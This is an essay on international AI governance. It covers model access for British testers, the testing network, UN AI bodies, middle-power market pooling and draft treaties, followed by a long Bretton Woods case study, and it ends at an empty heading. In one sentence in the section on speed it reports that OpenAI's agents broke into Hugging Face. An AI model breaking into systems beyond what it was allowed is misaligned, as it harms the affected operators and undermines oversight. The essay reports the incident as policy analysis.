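The weakest point is access to the models. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its model Mythos 5.1. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that by October the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

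AISI, the most successful of these institutes, was vulnerable to a single request from a foreign government even after three years of good work. On the build-first account, the companies should have come to rely on AISI, but AISI needed them more than they needed it. A law requiring companies to submit models before selling them in Britain would help, though a company could respond by selling there late or not at all.

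An institution's task can also shrink. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on science that keeps pace with the technology. That may be right, since governments that disagree about the dangers can still work together on measurement. But the change also moved the network further from a mandate to act on what it measures.

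China's absence from the network is a bigger gap. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), China has ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. The UN bodies include China, but they have no laboratory and no access to models. If the network and the UN bodies never join, governments would have no existing body ready to enlarge in a crisis that needed both Washington and Beijing.

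The UN bodies also have an early deadline. The Assembly can decide whether they continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, an earlier UN agreement on digital policy, in September 2027, about eighteen months after the Panel first met. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) notes that the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a harder job than the first. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, although the first co-chairs reported that views still differed even on the "institutional forms" of AI governance.

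Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that scientific bodies need both scientific independence and political legitimacy. When governments and scientists fail to balance the two, "institutions lose authority and wither".

### Whether AI will wait

The strongest reply to the build-first view is that AI may change faster than institutions can grow. Much of the support for this reply comes from the UN's own Panel. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the Panel said in its preliminary report that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, added that AI capabilities were outpacing both scientific understanding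 and "governments' ability to adapt". WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the Panel's warning that the window for effective global governance is open but may not stay open for long.

The network's record fits this worry. Its members took about twenty months to produce a first guidance document, and they left much of the work on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for later documents. In the month the first document came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the technology keeps moving at this rate, laboratories could have moved on to something else by the time the guidance on agents arrives.

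Supporters of building institutions first answer that speed is a problem for drafters as well. A treaty takes years to negotiate and ratify, and a text drafted in 2026 could become outdated just as easily as a testing method, though testers at least notice when their method stops working. Supporters also argue that institutions grow in jumps, so their slow growth in ordinary years is a poor guide to how fast they can grow after a shock. Britain had an institute within months of deciding to create one, and a national government can move faster than ten governments acting together.

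The second answer is sound only if the shock comes late enough. A body has to be competent before ministers will turn to it, so a severe crisis in 2027 would test institutions roughly as they are now. The answer also assumes the crisis will leave time to respond. If the first serious loss of control over an AI system could not be reversed, neither a larger institute nor a ready treaty would be much use afterwards, and only binding limits set beforehand would help. Neither side has a good account of how to get governments that currently refuse such limits to accept them.

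### Weak bodies as an excuse

Governments can use an institute or an annual meeting as an excuse for inaction as easily as a finished draft. There is already plenty of such activity. WAM's account of the Panel's report mentions more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, which are fragmented and have rarely been tested to see whether they work. Wilkinson and colleagues complain that recent efforts risk recording the deadlock among governments instead of changing it.

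There is some evidence on the other side. When 22 leaders called in September 2026 for stronger control of advanced AI, Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) listed the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore among the signatories. All four countries belong to the testing network, and having an institute had not persuaded their leaders that they had done enough. But the leaders of Britain, France and the United States, which are also members, did not sign, so membership seems to predict very little either way.

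Supporters of building institutions first would be easier to believe if they said in advance what would count as failure. A fair test is whether governments turn voluntary access to models into a legal right. If no government in the network outside the EU has done this by the end of 2027, after a year in which Britain chairs the G20 and the UN reviews its AI bodies, the narrow mandates are probably permanent.

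### Pooling tests and markets among middle powers

One proposal would give the institutes leverage without waiting for the United States or China. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, writing for Project Syndicate, propose that middle powers act together. These are countries with large economies or useful technology but no AI industry to match those two, such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they would let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies met agreed safety requirements, including mandatory tests before release and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and agree on red lines before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

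The two halves of the plan support each other. A small country that demands its own test gives a company a reason to skip that country, whereas a single test that opens a dozen markets saves the company money and gives it more to lose by refusing. The test has its legal basis in each member's domestic law, so nobody has to ratify a global treaty. Members can also share experts, which helps because few countries can hire enough people to examine the most advanced models alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more generally that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities individually, but that together they can keep some real choice over technology.

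Middle powers are starting to attract funding and political interest for work on AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in October for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invites bids for about $10 million in grants, on the view that these countries could serve as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers of agreements. Neutral verification would suit an American-Chinese deal, because each side might accept Singaporean or Swiss inspectors even though it would refuse the other's. It would also provide inspectors, which a draft treaty does not do on its own.

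The obstacles are serious. Middle powers want access to advanced AI, and Wilkinson and colleagues think fear of losing it has already made them less willing to regulate strictly. Any member could break with the others to get a new model sooner. The members also disagree about method. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

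Market access also gives countries leverage only over products that a company wants to sell abroad. It would not have obtained Mythos 5.1 for British testers while nobody outside the United States was allowed to have it, and it gives no influence over a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. According to The Indian Express, the Panel found that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15 per cent. Middle powers that pooled their market access could shape what companies sell to much of the world, but the most dangerous systems may not be for sale.

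## The case that power decides, and the case against founding institutions in a hurry

Supporters of the draft-first and build-first views assume that preparation changes what governments eventually create. Supporters of the power-first view disagree, and expect strong states to pick whichever plan suits them, or none. Other critics agree that plans matter, and for that reason fear what governments might adopt in an emergency.

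### Why weaker states join

Strong states can get their way without threats. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the American political scientist Lloyd Gruber explains how weaker states can join an institution freely and still end up worse off. One of his main cases, also set out in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999), is the European Monetary System, a 1979 arrangement that limited exchange-rate movements between European currencies. Gruber argues that Italy and Britain would have preferred no system at all, and joined only because their neighbours were going ahead and staying outside looked worse. Scholars usually treat the system as a model of states cooperating for their common benefit.

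Suppose a government values the status quo at 10, membership in a new body at 7, and being left out of that body at 4. It will refuse to join as long as refusing preserves the status quo. If stronger states can found the body without it, the status quo is no longer available, and it signs to get 7 instead of 4. Nobody has coerced it, and a count of signatures would make the design look popular, even though the government preferred having no new body.

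In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2009), Gruber argues that states have more bargaining power if they mind least having no institution, or if they can take away everyone else's option of having none. The United States has the first advantage on AI, since its government has rejected global control of the technology. It also has most of the known computing power, so it could gain the second advantage by starting a control system with a few partners. One proposed agreement to halt work on superintelligent AI would deliberately use this mechanism. A coalition led by the United States and China would give members access to AI chips for running existing models, while states outside would get none and the coalition might disrupt their AI projects.

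The usual historical example is Bretton Woods, where the result was closer to White's plan than to Keynes's, as the IMF historian James Boughton has discussed. For AI, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy comes close to the view that power decides in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He thinks an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency is unlikely, and considers the Pentagon's position a major factor. But his main reason is that he considers verification practically impossible, because states keep advanced work secret and the technology spreads quickly into many systems. If he is right, power is not the only obstacle, because two willing superpowers would still have trouble policing an agreement.

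### What would refute the power-first view

The view that power decides is easy to make unfalsifiable. If historians treat the institution a strong state accepted as evidence of what it wanted, strong states will always seem to have got what they wanted. A fair test needs evidence of their aims from before the talks, such as cabinet papers or opening positions.

A strong state that gave up a stated aim because somebody else's text had already set the terms of discussion, and got nothing in return, would be strong evidence against the view that power decides. Two crises with similar balances of power that produced different institutions because only one had a plan ready would also be strong evidence against it. Historians could also look for strong states that accepted a clause as harmless and later found that it stopped them from doing something they cared about.

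The International Criminal Court is a partial counterexample. Governments negotiated its statute from a draft that the UN's International Law Commission had finished in 1994, and 120 states voted for it in Rome in 1998, while the United States and China voted against it. Weaker states can therefore found an institution that two of the strongest oppose. A defender of the power-first view would reply that the Court has had little power over either country. That reply is strong for AI, because an agency without the United States and China could not inspect most of the places where companies train advanced models.

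Gruber's position is milder than the power-first view. He accepts that some institutions matter, and says that negotiators take every participant into account to some degree, though not equally. Richard Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a review of Gruber's book, credits him with new insight into why states join bodies that they should avoid according to balance-of-power reasoning, but rejects his explanation of why institutions have grown in number and strength.

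The power-first view also takes the interests of strong states as given. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, makes the same criticism of proposals for such treaties. It says they treat signatories as abstract geopolitical variables and seldom consider how China's leaders would react to a particular clause. If officials inside each government disagree about AI, a plan could strengthen one faction against another. The power-first view could then claim only that a plan has to suit somebody powerful. If several plans would, it may still matter which one is ready.

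### The fear of a hurried founding

The Canadian journalist Naomi Klein makes the best-known argument against using crises to push through ready-made plans in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007). She argues that free-market reformers learned to use coups, wars and economic collapses to pass measures the public would otherwise have resisted. "Shocked societies often give up the things they would otherwise fiercely protect," she writes (quoted in a review by Sean Hurley). The idea that crises open the way for radical change is very old, as a review on Klein's website points out, and Karl Marx was among its notable proponents. Klein claims that in the late twentieth century a group of intellectuals, executives and politicians turned it into a deliberate programme, inspired by Friedman's remark about ideas lying around.

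Klein's main case is Chile, where economists, many of them trained at the University of Chicago, wrote a long free-market programme before the military coup of September 1973. People called it "the Brick" because it was so thick. Klein writes that the new rulers had it on their desks the day after the coup. Some of the changes outlasted the dictatorship, including the private pension accounts it introduced in 1981. Klein says such policies would "tie the hands of fragile new democracies", in a passage reproduced in a blog review of *The Shock Doctrine* (2009).

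Klein's critics dispute her account of both Friedman and Chile. *The Klein Doctrine*, a libertarian reply, objects that she portrays Friedman as welcoming crises because they left people too disoriented to resist, when he wrote in his preface only of keeping alternatives available. spiked's *Capitalism in ruthless profit-making shock* (2007) denies that mass trauma explains what happened in Chile. It argues that workers found it harder to resist wage cuts because the regime had destroyed their political organisations and leadership, and that many remained deeply resentful. Hardt, in *The Violence of Capital*, adds that Friedman's ideas were already well established in Chile before the coup.

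The critics' explanation applies better to international institutions than Klein's does, because an emergency can shut out the people who would normally object, but it does not traumatise governments. Smaller states may be left out of the negotiations, and parliaments may see the text only after ministers have signed it. People who already had a text, technical staff and access to ministers would then have the most influence. That describes the large AI companies at least as well as it describes AI safety campaigners.

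The claim that crises favour one side of politics has less support. *Naomi Klein's Brand* (2023) questions whether shocks help the right, and objects that "neoliberal" is an ambiguous label used by critics of the policies it describes. Britain's post-war welfare state also grew out of a plan written during an emergency, William Beveridge's 1942 report on social insurance. Even Klein, the leading critic of shock politics, argued in *This Changes Everything* (2014) that popular movements could use the climate crisis for their own ends, so she does not recommend going into a crisis without a plan.

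### Powers that outlast the emergency

International bodies have legislated in a hurry before. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the fifteen members of the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373. It obliged all 189 UN member states to make financing terrorism a crime and to report to a new committee, which still exists, on what they had done. The resolution did not define terrorism, so each government was free to apply its own definition.

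Emergency powers in national law can be hard to end even when legislators plan for it. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks and gave sixteen of its surveillance provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006, it made fourteen of them permanent.

Heads of government have their own reason to favor hurried international rules. They can present a signed agreement to their parliaments as final, and so get past domestic opponents they could not otherwise have beaten.

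An AI agency could acquire unusually intrusive powers in this way. The proposed agreement led by the United States and China would restrict machine-learning research that might lead to superintelligence, and officials would keep an updated list of permitted work. States would monitor thousands or tens of thousands of researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and the halt might last for decades. Its drafters admit that they do not yet have good answers about what the article on research should say, but ministers might adopt it anyway in an emergency.

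One answer is to give the agency a very narrow mandate, which would also make it easier for states to accept. Another is to set an expiry date, although this would give any powerful member that had lost interest an easy way to end the agreement. Publishing a draft early gives critics time to find the dangerous clauses, but this helps less if governments can adopt parts of the draft separately. Ministers could then take the powers of inspection and leave out the right of appeal.

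### Drafts by outsiders

Another objection is that governments will ignore texts by researchers and campaigners, so these will do neither good nor harm. Several already exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft that would stop AI development above a certain amount of computation, and says that few people had tried to write concrete proposals. No government is known to have based negotiations on it. MIRI, which has published drafts of its own, says it has more to offer on ambitious proposals than on ones that would be easy to pass.

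Supporters of an AI treaty have argued online about whether such drafts are useful. One of them wrote that critics might be right that nobody knows what a treaty would look like in technical terms, but that this was no reason to wait, because governments that share a clear goal begin with a general agreement and work out the rules by bargaining. Nuclear arms control developed through many separate treaties, whereas the Baruch Plan of 1946 offered a complete solution at the start and failed. The pandemic negotiations had the opposite problem, because governments began them without agreeing on what they wanted to achieve.

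A reader replied that MIRI had already published an example treaty, so it was possible to say what one would contain. The writer answered that such drafts would go nowhere and would not determine the contents of any real treaty. Others defended publishing them as a way to state what the drafters think would be enough. If campaigners ask only for what seems politically possible, they may get it and find it too weak.

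The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A published draft shows that a treaty can be written and lets people argue about particular articles, but it cannot show that governments would accept it. Aaron Scher of MIRI, speaking in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, asks whether a proposed treaty would prevent the danger and whether other countries could verify compliance. He cites precedents to argue that its terms are "not totally unprecedented". MIRI expects several agreements to cover the different mechanisms, and its drafters have little confidence in their withdrawal terms, which governments would probably fight over.

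The drafts have changed in response to politics. MIRI's first version had a highly centralised international authority do the verification. The later version leaves most of that work to the United States, China and perhaps a few other members, using their own intelligence services, while the international body coordinates. Strong states would probably find this easier to accept, but smaller members would depend on what those states chose to tell them.

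An earlier campaigners' draft had mixed results. In 1997, a group of lawyers, scientists and doctors wrote a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, with detailed provisions for eliminating the weapons in phases, and Costa Rica had the UN circulate it. Governments did not adopt its design. In 2017 they negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a much shorter text that left most of the detail about elimination for later, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

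### Where the positions part

The disagreements come down to five factual questions:

- Do plans change outcomes? Supporters of drafting and people who fear a hurried founding both think so, while supporters of the other two views give plans much less weight.
- Do plans survive politics? Governments may adopt a design and remove the clauses that its authors considered essential, in which case the credit for a good draft is smaller than it looks.
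- How long do windows last? If they close within weeks, governments can use only texts and institutions that already exist. If they stay open for years, there is time to write something new and let critics read it.
- Whom does a crisis empower? It could be heads of government, existing agencies, AI companies or the strongest states, and the danger of acting quickly depends a great deal on which.
- Can anyone design for AI in advance? A draft about the wrong technology may be useless or harmful, but rules on voting, reporting and inspection might remain usable even if the technology changes.

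## Bretton Woods: how far the Keynes and White plans shaped the result

The conference that founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank lasted three weeks, but British and American officials had spent almost three years preparing for it. If plans ever shape institutions, they should have shaped the Fund's charter, the Articles of Agreement. But White, whose plan mostly prevailed, worked for the country with most of the money, so we would expect the same result if power mattered more than plans.

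### From two drafts to one conference

Keynes began before White. In November 1940 Britain's Ministry of Information asked him to rebut a German scheme for a post-war "New Order", but he judged it more favourably than the ministry presumably wanted. He wrote his own plan for the Treasury on 8 September 1941. *Keynes as a Planner and Negotiator* (Hirai 2019) lists three more drafts by January 1942 and dates the War Cabinet's approval to May. On 28 August a Treasury official, Frederick Phillips, sent the plan to White. Keynes had already sketched the plan's central idea, an international bank money, in a 1930 book.

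White began work on his plan at the end of 1941. According to Treasury legend, Henry Morgenthau, the Secretary, dreamed of an international currency on the night of 13 December and telephoned White the next morning. White had an outline ready by 30 December, which suggests that he had already written parts of it. A full draft followed in March 1942 and was redated April. Mikesell (1994) reports in *The Bretton Woods Debates* that neither White nor Keynes saw the other's plan before writing his own. Mikesell joined White's staff in September 1942 and attended many of the later talks, so his memoir is close to the events but not neutral.

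White wanted an international conference at once, but Roosevelt insisted that officials study the plan inside the government first, and they cut much of it. In the April draft the Fund could have vetoed members' monetary and price policies, members would have had to start lowering their tariffs within a year, and countries joining the Bank would have signed a "magna carta" of human rights. The State Department and the Federal Reserve objected to much of this, and White readily gave it up to win agreement on the core.

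Newspapers got hold of both plans in early 1943, and the two governments published them on 7 and 8 April. Riddle's *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization* (1943) described them as tentative proposals, and both changed a great deal over the following year. Experts from nineteen countries discussed them in Washington in June. British and American negotiators then held nine meetings between 15 September and 9 October and settled most of the remaining issues by letter and cable.

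The result was a Joint Statement of principles for the Fund, published on 21 April 1944. *Time* magazine credited it to 100-odd experts from 34 nations, but the two treasuries had done nearly all the bargaining, often with Canada as mediator. The statement was not binding, and governments would give final approval only after a formal conference had turned the principles into definite proposals. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for AI.

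Seventeen countries met in Atlantic City in the second half of June to prepare for the conference, and delegations proposed some seventy amendments. American Treasury staff spent much of their time writing memoranda on why the other delegations should drop them. On 1 July, more than 700 delegates from forty-four countries began work at Bretton Woods. Mikesell calls the conference "a drafting meeting", because the Americans and British had already agreed on the substance and, with the Canadians, quickly rejected most motions that departed from the Joint Statement.

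### Keynes's clearing union

In his draft of 11 February 1942, reprinted by the IMF (1996), Keynes proposed an International Clearing Union that would serve countries as a bank serves its customers. Every central bank would hold an account in a new currency, bancor, whose value would be fixed in gold but could be changed. A country would build up a credit if it earned more abroad than it spent, and a debit if it spent more than it earned. Members would pay nothing in beforehand. Since one member's debit is always another's credit, and no money can leave the system, the Union could never run out of funds.

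Each member would have a quota based on its prewar trade and could overdraw up to that amount. Members would pay 1 per cent a year on the part of their average balance above a quarter of the quota, and a further 1 per cent on the part above half, whether the balance was a credit or a debit. Keynes believed the old system had left all the adjusting to debtors, who protected themselves by cutting imports and so spread the slump to their trading partners. Under his plan, a country with a large surplus would have a reason to buy more, lend more or let its currency rise. He admitted that the scheme could work without the charges, but thought them a useful signal.

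### White's stabilisation fund

White proposed a pool to which each member would subscribe some gold and a larger amount of its own currency or government securities. A country in deficit could use more of its own currency to buy the foreign currency it needed from the pool. The pool could lend only what it held, and a creditor's liability was limited to its subscription. White had in mind an American share of $2.5 billion to $3 billion, roughly the size of a stabilisation fund that the US Treasury already controlled, so the government could pay without asking Congress for new money.

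The Fund could restrict purchases by a member that was doing too little to correct a lasting deficit. No member could change its exchange rate without the approval of three-quarters of the votes, and the United States expected to hold more than a quarter of them.

The Fund would hold a pool of separate currencies and could run short of one, almost certainly the dollar after the war. In early 1943 White added a scarce-currency clause. If the Fund declared a currency scarce, it would ration what it had left, and members could restrict their dealings in that currency. This was the nearest White came to penalising a surplus country. The clause embarrassed the American delegation because it would have allowed the kind of discrimination against American exports that they wanted the Fund to end. White replied that the Fund would never need to use the clause, and the Fund has never used it.

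### One deficit under each plan

Suppose a country has a quota of $100 million in Keynes's Union and, for three years, spends $25 million a year more abroad than it earns there.

In the first year, the debit of a country with a $100 million quota rises to $25 million, the most that Keynes's draft allowed in a year without permission. The country pays no charge, because its average balance stays below a quarter of its quota. In the second year the debit rises to $50 million, an average of $37.5 million, and the country pays 1 per cent on the $12.5 million above a quarter of its quota, or $125,000. It may now also devalue its currency by up to 5 per cent without permission. In the third year the debit passes half the quota and reaches $75 million. The Union's board may then require the country to devalue, control capital leaving the country, or surrender some of its gold. The charge for the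 year is $500,000. A trading partner that had the same quota and earned the whole surplus would pay the same charges.

Under White's plan of April 1942, the country subscribes $25 million in gold and $75 million in its own currency and securities. It may then buy up to $75 million in foreign currency, exactly enough to cover the three years, if the Fund does not object to its policies. Since $25 million of that only replaces the gold it paid in, the net credit is $50 million.

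The sum also depends on where the deficit arises. Suppose that each year the country owes the United States $40 million and earns $15 million from Britain. Keynes's Union would record only the net $25 million. Under White's plan, the country could not use its sterling to pay the American bill unless Britain agreed to convert it, so it might have to buy $40 million in dollars a year and would reach its limit before the end of the second year. British negotiators pressed this point for months. The Joint Statement addressed it only indirectly, in a clause about not restricting current payments.

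The final Articles gave debtors easier terms than White's first draft. Each year a member could buy foreign currency worth 25 per cent of its quota, until the Fund's holdings of that member's currency reached twice the quota. A country with a quota of $100 million, of which it had paid $75 million in its own currency, could buy $125 million over five years. The Fund could still challenge a member's right to buy.

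In practice the gap between the plans was much wider than in this example, because the same country would have had a far larger quota from Keynes than from White. Mikesell's figures for the published plans and the final agreement are:

| | Keynes's plan | White's plan | Final Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | about $38 billion in overdraft rights | at least $5 billion in subscriptions | $8.8 billion in subscriptions |
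| Most the United States might have to provide | about $30 billion | $3.2 billion in the first illustrative list | $2.75 billion |
| What limited the American share | other countries' quotas | its own subscription | its own subscription |

The figure of $30 billion is a worst case, in which every other member overdraws to its limit and the United States earns the whole surplus. With a quota of about $8 billion, the United States would also have paid about $540 million a year in charges on that surplus at Keynes's rates. One critic at the US Treasury estimated the possible exposure at $75 billion or more within a decade. Another economist there pointed out that, by the same logic, Iceland might have to lend nearly 300 times its national income.

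Keynes's supporters had reasonable answers. Other countries would have surpluses too, the United States could reduce its own surplus if it chose, and the board could act against persistent debtors. Keynes also suggested measures to keep the United States from accumulating too large a share of the credits, but nobody found a workable formula, and traders would have begun to doubt bancor as the United States neared any limit. These answers probably mattered less than the need for Congress to approve a commitment with no fixed ceiling.

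### What survived from each text

By the spring of 1943 Keynes expected the Americans to prevail on the form of the scheme, and he told the economist Roy Harrod that the British would do well to "accept their dress". He kept pressing his own plan partly because he feared that the Americans might abandon theirs, and hoped that competition would give them some patriotic attachment to it. So a draft can help its author in bargaining even if nobody adopts it.

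Keynes then tried to get the substance of his plan into White's. White's draft included a unit called unitas, in which the Fund would keep its accounts. In September 1943 Keynes proposed that members hold balances in unitas and pay one another with it, which would have made it in effect bancor. White recognised this and refused. By December Keynes no longer thought the point worth a breach, and the negotiators dropped unitas.

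| Feature | Where it came from | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions in gold and national currency | White | Adopted |
| Votes tied to subscriptions | White | Adopted |
| Conditions on use of the Fund | White; Keynes wanted automatic rights up to a limit | Adopted in ambiguous wording |
| Annual drawing limit of a quarter of the quota | Same fraction as in Keynes's 1942 draft | Adopted |
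| Fund approval for exchange-rate changes | Both, White's version being stricter | Adopted, with members free to make the first 10 per cent of changes |
| Permission to control capital movements | Both | Adopted |
| Long transition before ending exchange controls | Keynes and the British negotiators | Adopted |
| Scarce-currency clause | White | Adopted, never used |
| Bancor and automatic clearing | Keynes | Rejected |
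| Charges on surplus countries | Keynes | Rejected |
| Powers over tariffs and domestic prices | White | Dropped before the talks with Britain |

Boughton concluded in a 1998 article for the IMF's magazine that the compromise kept much of the flavour of White's plan. White himself thought it "much more like the American plan". But his draft of April 1942 would have created a Fund that was smaller, harder to borrow from and much more intrusive. The changes came partly from the British and partly from White's rivals in Washington.

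The World Bank's purpose and its link to the Fund came from White. He made membership of the Fund a condition of joining the Bank, which gave countries a reason to accept the Fund's rules. Negotiators spent only one day on the Bank in the autumn of 1943. British and other delegates then rewrote much of the plan on the ship to Atlantic City in June 1944, so that the Bank would mostly guarantee private loans and could call on four-fifths of its capital only to cover defaults. The Americans accepted these changes, and because little remained in dispute, a few weeks of drafting were enough to finish the Bank's terms.

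### Power and preparation

Boughton, who knows White's papers better than most, wrote in his 1998 article that White's plan prevailed over Keynes's because of American economic and political strength rather than any intellectual superiority on White's part. Few historians would dispute this.

Boughton has also argued that White's influence came from more than being on the stronger side. In *Why White, Not Keynes?* (2002), he wrote that White was more committed than Keynes to arrangements that included many countries, and that he put more weight on monetary discipline. According to Boughton's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024), Keynes would have preferred a deal between Britain and the United States, while White organised a series of small preparatory meetings with other governments. *Overshadowed Founder* (2022), a review of Boughton's biography in Finance & Development, lists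 among White's main insights that the allies had to design the system while they were still fighting the war.

American power was least subtle in the quotas, which determined each member's subscription, borrowing rights and votes. In April 1943 White asked Mikesell for a formula and told him what it should produce. The United States was to get about $2.9 billion, Britain about half that, the Soviet Union a little less than Britain and China somewhat less again, because this was the ranking that the President and the Secretary of State had agreed on. Mikesell spent four days trying different weights, and had to estimate many countries' national incomes himself. He arrived at

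quota = (0.02*Y* + 0.05*R* + 0.10*M* + 0.10*V*) × (1 + *X*/*Y*),

where *Y* is national income, *R* gold and dollar reserves, *M* average imports, *V* the largest variation in exports and *X* average exports. Even then the formula gave France more than China, so officials changed some of the numbers by hand.

At the conference, Mikesell gave the quota committee a twenty-minute talk that made the process sound scientific, without revealing the formula. Pierre Mendès-France, who led the French delegation, was furious that his country ranked below China. Mikesell had worked out the formula backwards from a political ranking, but it became the technical starting point for later bargaining, and the Fund still used a modified version in its 1987 quota review.

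The view that American power decided the result doesn't easily explain the form the settlement took, because several forms would have served American interests. Bitsen argues in *Engineering of Global Monetary Orders* that the system could have relied much less on gold, or even used a version of bancor, and still left the United States dominant. On this view, American interests left the role of gold open, and White's own opinions decided it.

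Keynes had more influence before the governments ratified the Articles than afterwards. Before ratification, the Americans conceded points to him on access to the Fund, exchange rates and the transition period. Afterwards, they saw no need to be careful. At the inaugural meeting in Savannah, Georgia, in March 1946, they placed the Fund in Washington, although Keynes wanted New York, and insisted on well-paid, full-time directors who represented governments, although he wanted international civil servants to run it. The Articles had left the choice of city open and were vague about the directors. Mikesell records no comparable attempt to reopen points that the Articles had settled clearly. The agreed text therefore seems to have restrained the strongest member where it was specific.

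This doesn't refute the view that power mattered most, because the United States got Britain's signature in return. American negotiators also had to keep Congress in mind, so they may have given up less in some of their concessions to foreigners than they pretended.

### Shared ideas

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues instead that interests alone did not determine the post-war settlement, because people within each government wanted quite different things, and that a consensus among British and American economists settled the outcome. Bitsen contrasts this account with Richard Gardner's, which explains the settlement by power. He summarises Ikenberry as holding that Keynes and White had basically the same ideas about money and differed mainly because they answered to different governments.

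There is good evidence that Keynes and White drew on a common stock of ideas. Working separately, both proposed stable but adjustable exchange rates, controls on capital movements, and an international body that would lend reserves to countries in deficit. The Bank of England's history of its war years notes that both men had the currency disorders of the 1920s in mind and did not intend to repeat them. Two planners with different assumptions would have had much more trouble merging their drafts.

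The expert consensus was narrower than the phrase suggests. Hubert Henderson, at the British Treasury, preferred managed trade and barter deals between pairs of countries, and attacked Keynes's plan from start to finish. The Bank of England strongly opposed the Anglo-American draft in early 1944, partly because it feared losing its own discretion. Hirai describes Keynes as defending the draft almost single-handed for months. In the United States, the leading New York bankers called the Fund premature or undesirable. Economists at the Federal Reserve and in the State Department wanted a larger fund, more flexible exchange rates or more attention to preventing depressions.

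Those who agreed were mostly those assigned to draft. In Washington, the Cabinet Committee decided early to focus discussion on White's plan. Mikesell attributes this to Morgenthau's closeness to the President, and adds that it was "in any case, the only plan available" until officials learned of Keynes's in early 1943. White's draft thus had an effect well before any foreign government saw it, because the other departments criticised his text instead of writing their own. They could remove clauses but seldom replaced the design. I give this early influence more weight than the intellectual agreement between Keynes and White or the balance of power between their countries, because neither explains why the Treasury's version of American interests prevailed in Washington.

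### What would have happened without the drafts

If neither man had written a plan, the United States would still have had strong ways to get what it wanted. It had already made Britain promise, in return for wartime aid, not to discriminate in trade. In December 1945 it lent Britain $3.75 billion at 2 per cent interest, on condition that sterling earned in current trade became convertible within a year of the loan agreement taking effect. This condition was much stricter than anything in the Fund's Articles, and the United States imposed it without an international organisation.

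Most New York bankers preferred the economist John Williams's "key-currency" proposal to the Fund. Under his proposal, the United States would lend heavily to Britain and stabilise the main currencies used in trade. Without the Keynes and White drafts, the most likely outcome would therefore have been a large loan to Britain, perhaps with a stabilisation pact among a few rich countries like the one that the United States, Britain and France made in 1936. European countries might later have set up a clearing system among themselves, as they did in 1950, because the Fund had no mechanism for clearing and declined to run one.

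Without the plans, there would probably have been no permanent body with some forty members, its own staff and a charter. Mikesell thinks that neither the Fund nor the Bank would have come into being if the plans had not been well advanced before the war ended, because governments then faced many urgent problems that neither institution could solve. He had worked on White's staff and so had reason to think the work important, but the sequence of events supports him. Congress approved American membership in July 1945, while the war with Japan continued, after the Treasury had sent speakers across the country to present the Fund as a defence against another world war. In a poll in June 1946, after the war had ended, only 10 per cent of Americans approved of the British loan without reservations.

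However, Congress also approved the loan to Britain, partly because relations with the Soviet Union had worsened. A proposal for a fund might have passed in 1946 or 1947 as a measure against communism, though probably without the universal membership that White wanted. The International Trade Organization went to Congress later and was never created, which suggests that delay was dangerous, but trade was also a harder subject.

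Canada also proposed an exchange union, the French had a scheme, and the State Department had its own design for an investment agency. Canada's plan was based on White's and might not have existed without him, but someone else would very likely have written a plan if Keynes and White had not. The case that drafting mattered is therefore stronger if it rests on having some workable text under discussion by 1943 than if it rests on the genius of either man.

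The drafts also do not account for the whole post-war monetary order. Mikesell considers the Fund largely irrelevant for its first fifteen years, when American aid and the European clearing system did much of what it was meant to do. The exchange-rate system at the centre of that order ended after the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, but the Fund's rules about voting, quotas and conditions have lasted much longer.

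One of Keynes's rejected ideas also returned. Because the Fund depended on the dollar, world reserves could grow only if the United States kept supplying dollars, which would eventually make people doubt that it could redeem them in gold. In 1969 members authorised the Fund to create a reserve asset, the special drawing right. Mikesell sees Keynes's proposal of September 1943 for unitas as a clear forerunner. The proposal was workable, but governments did not want such a solution until the dollar was in crisis.

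### What carries over to AI

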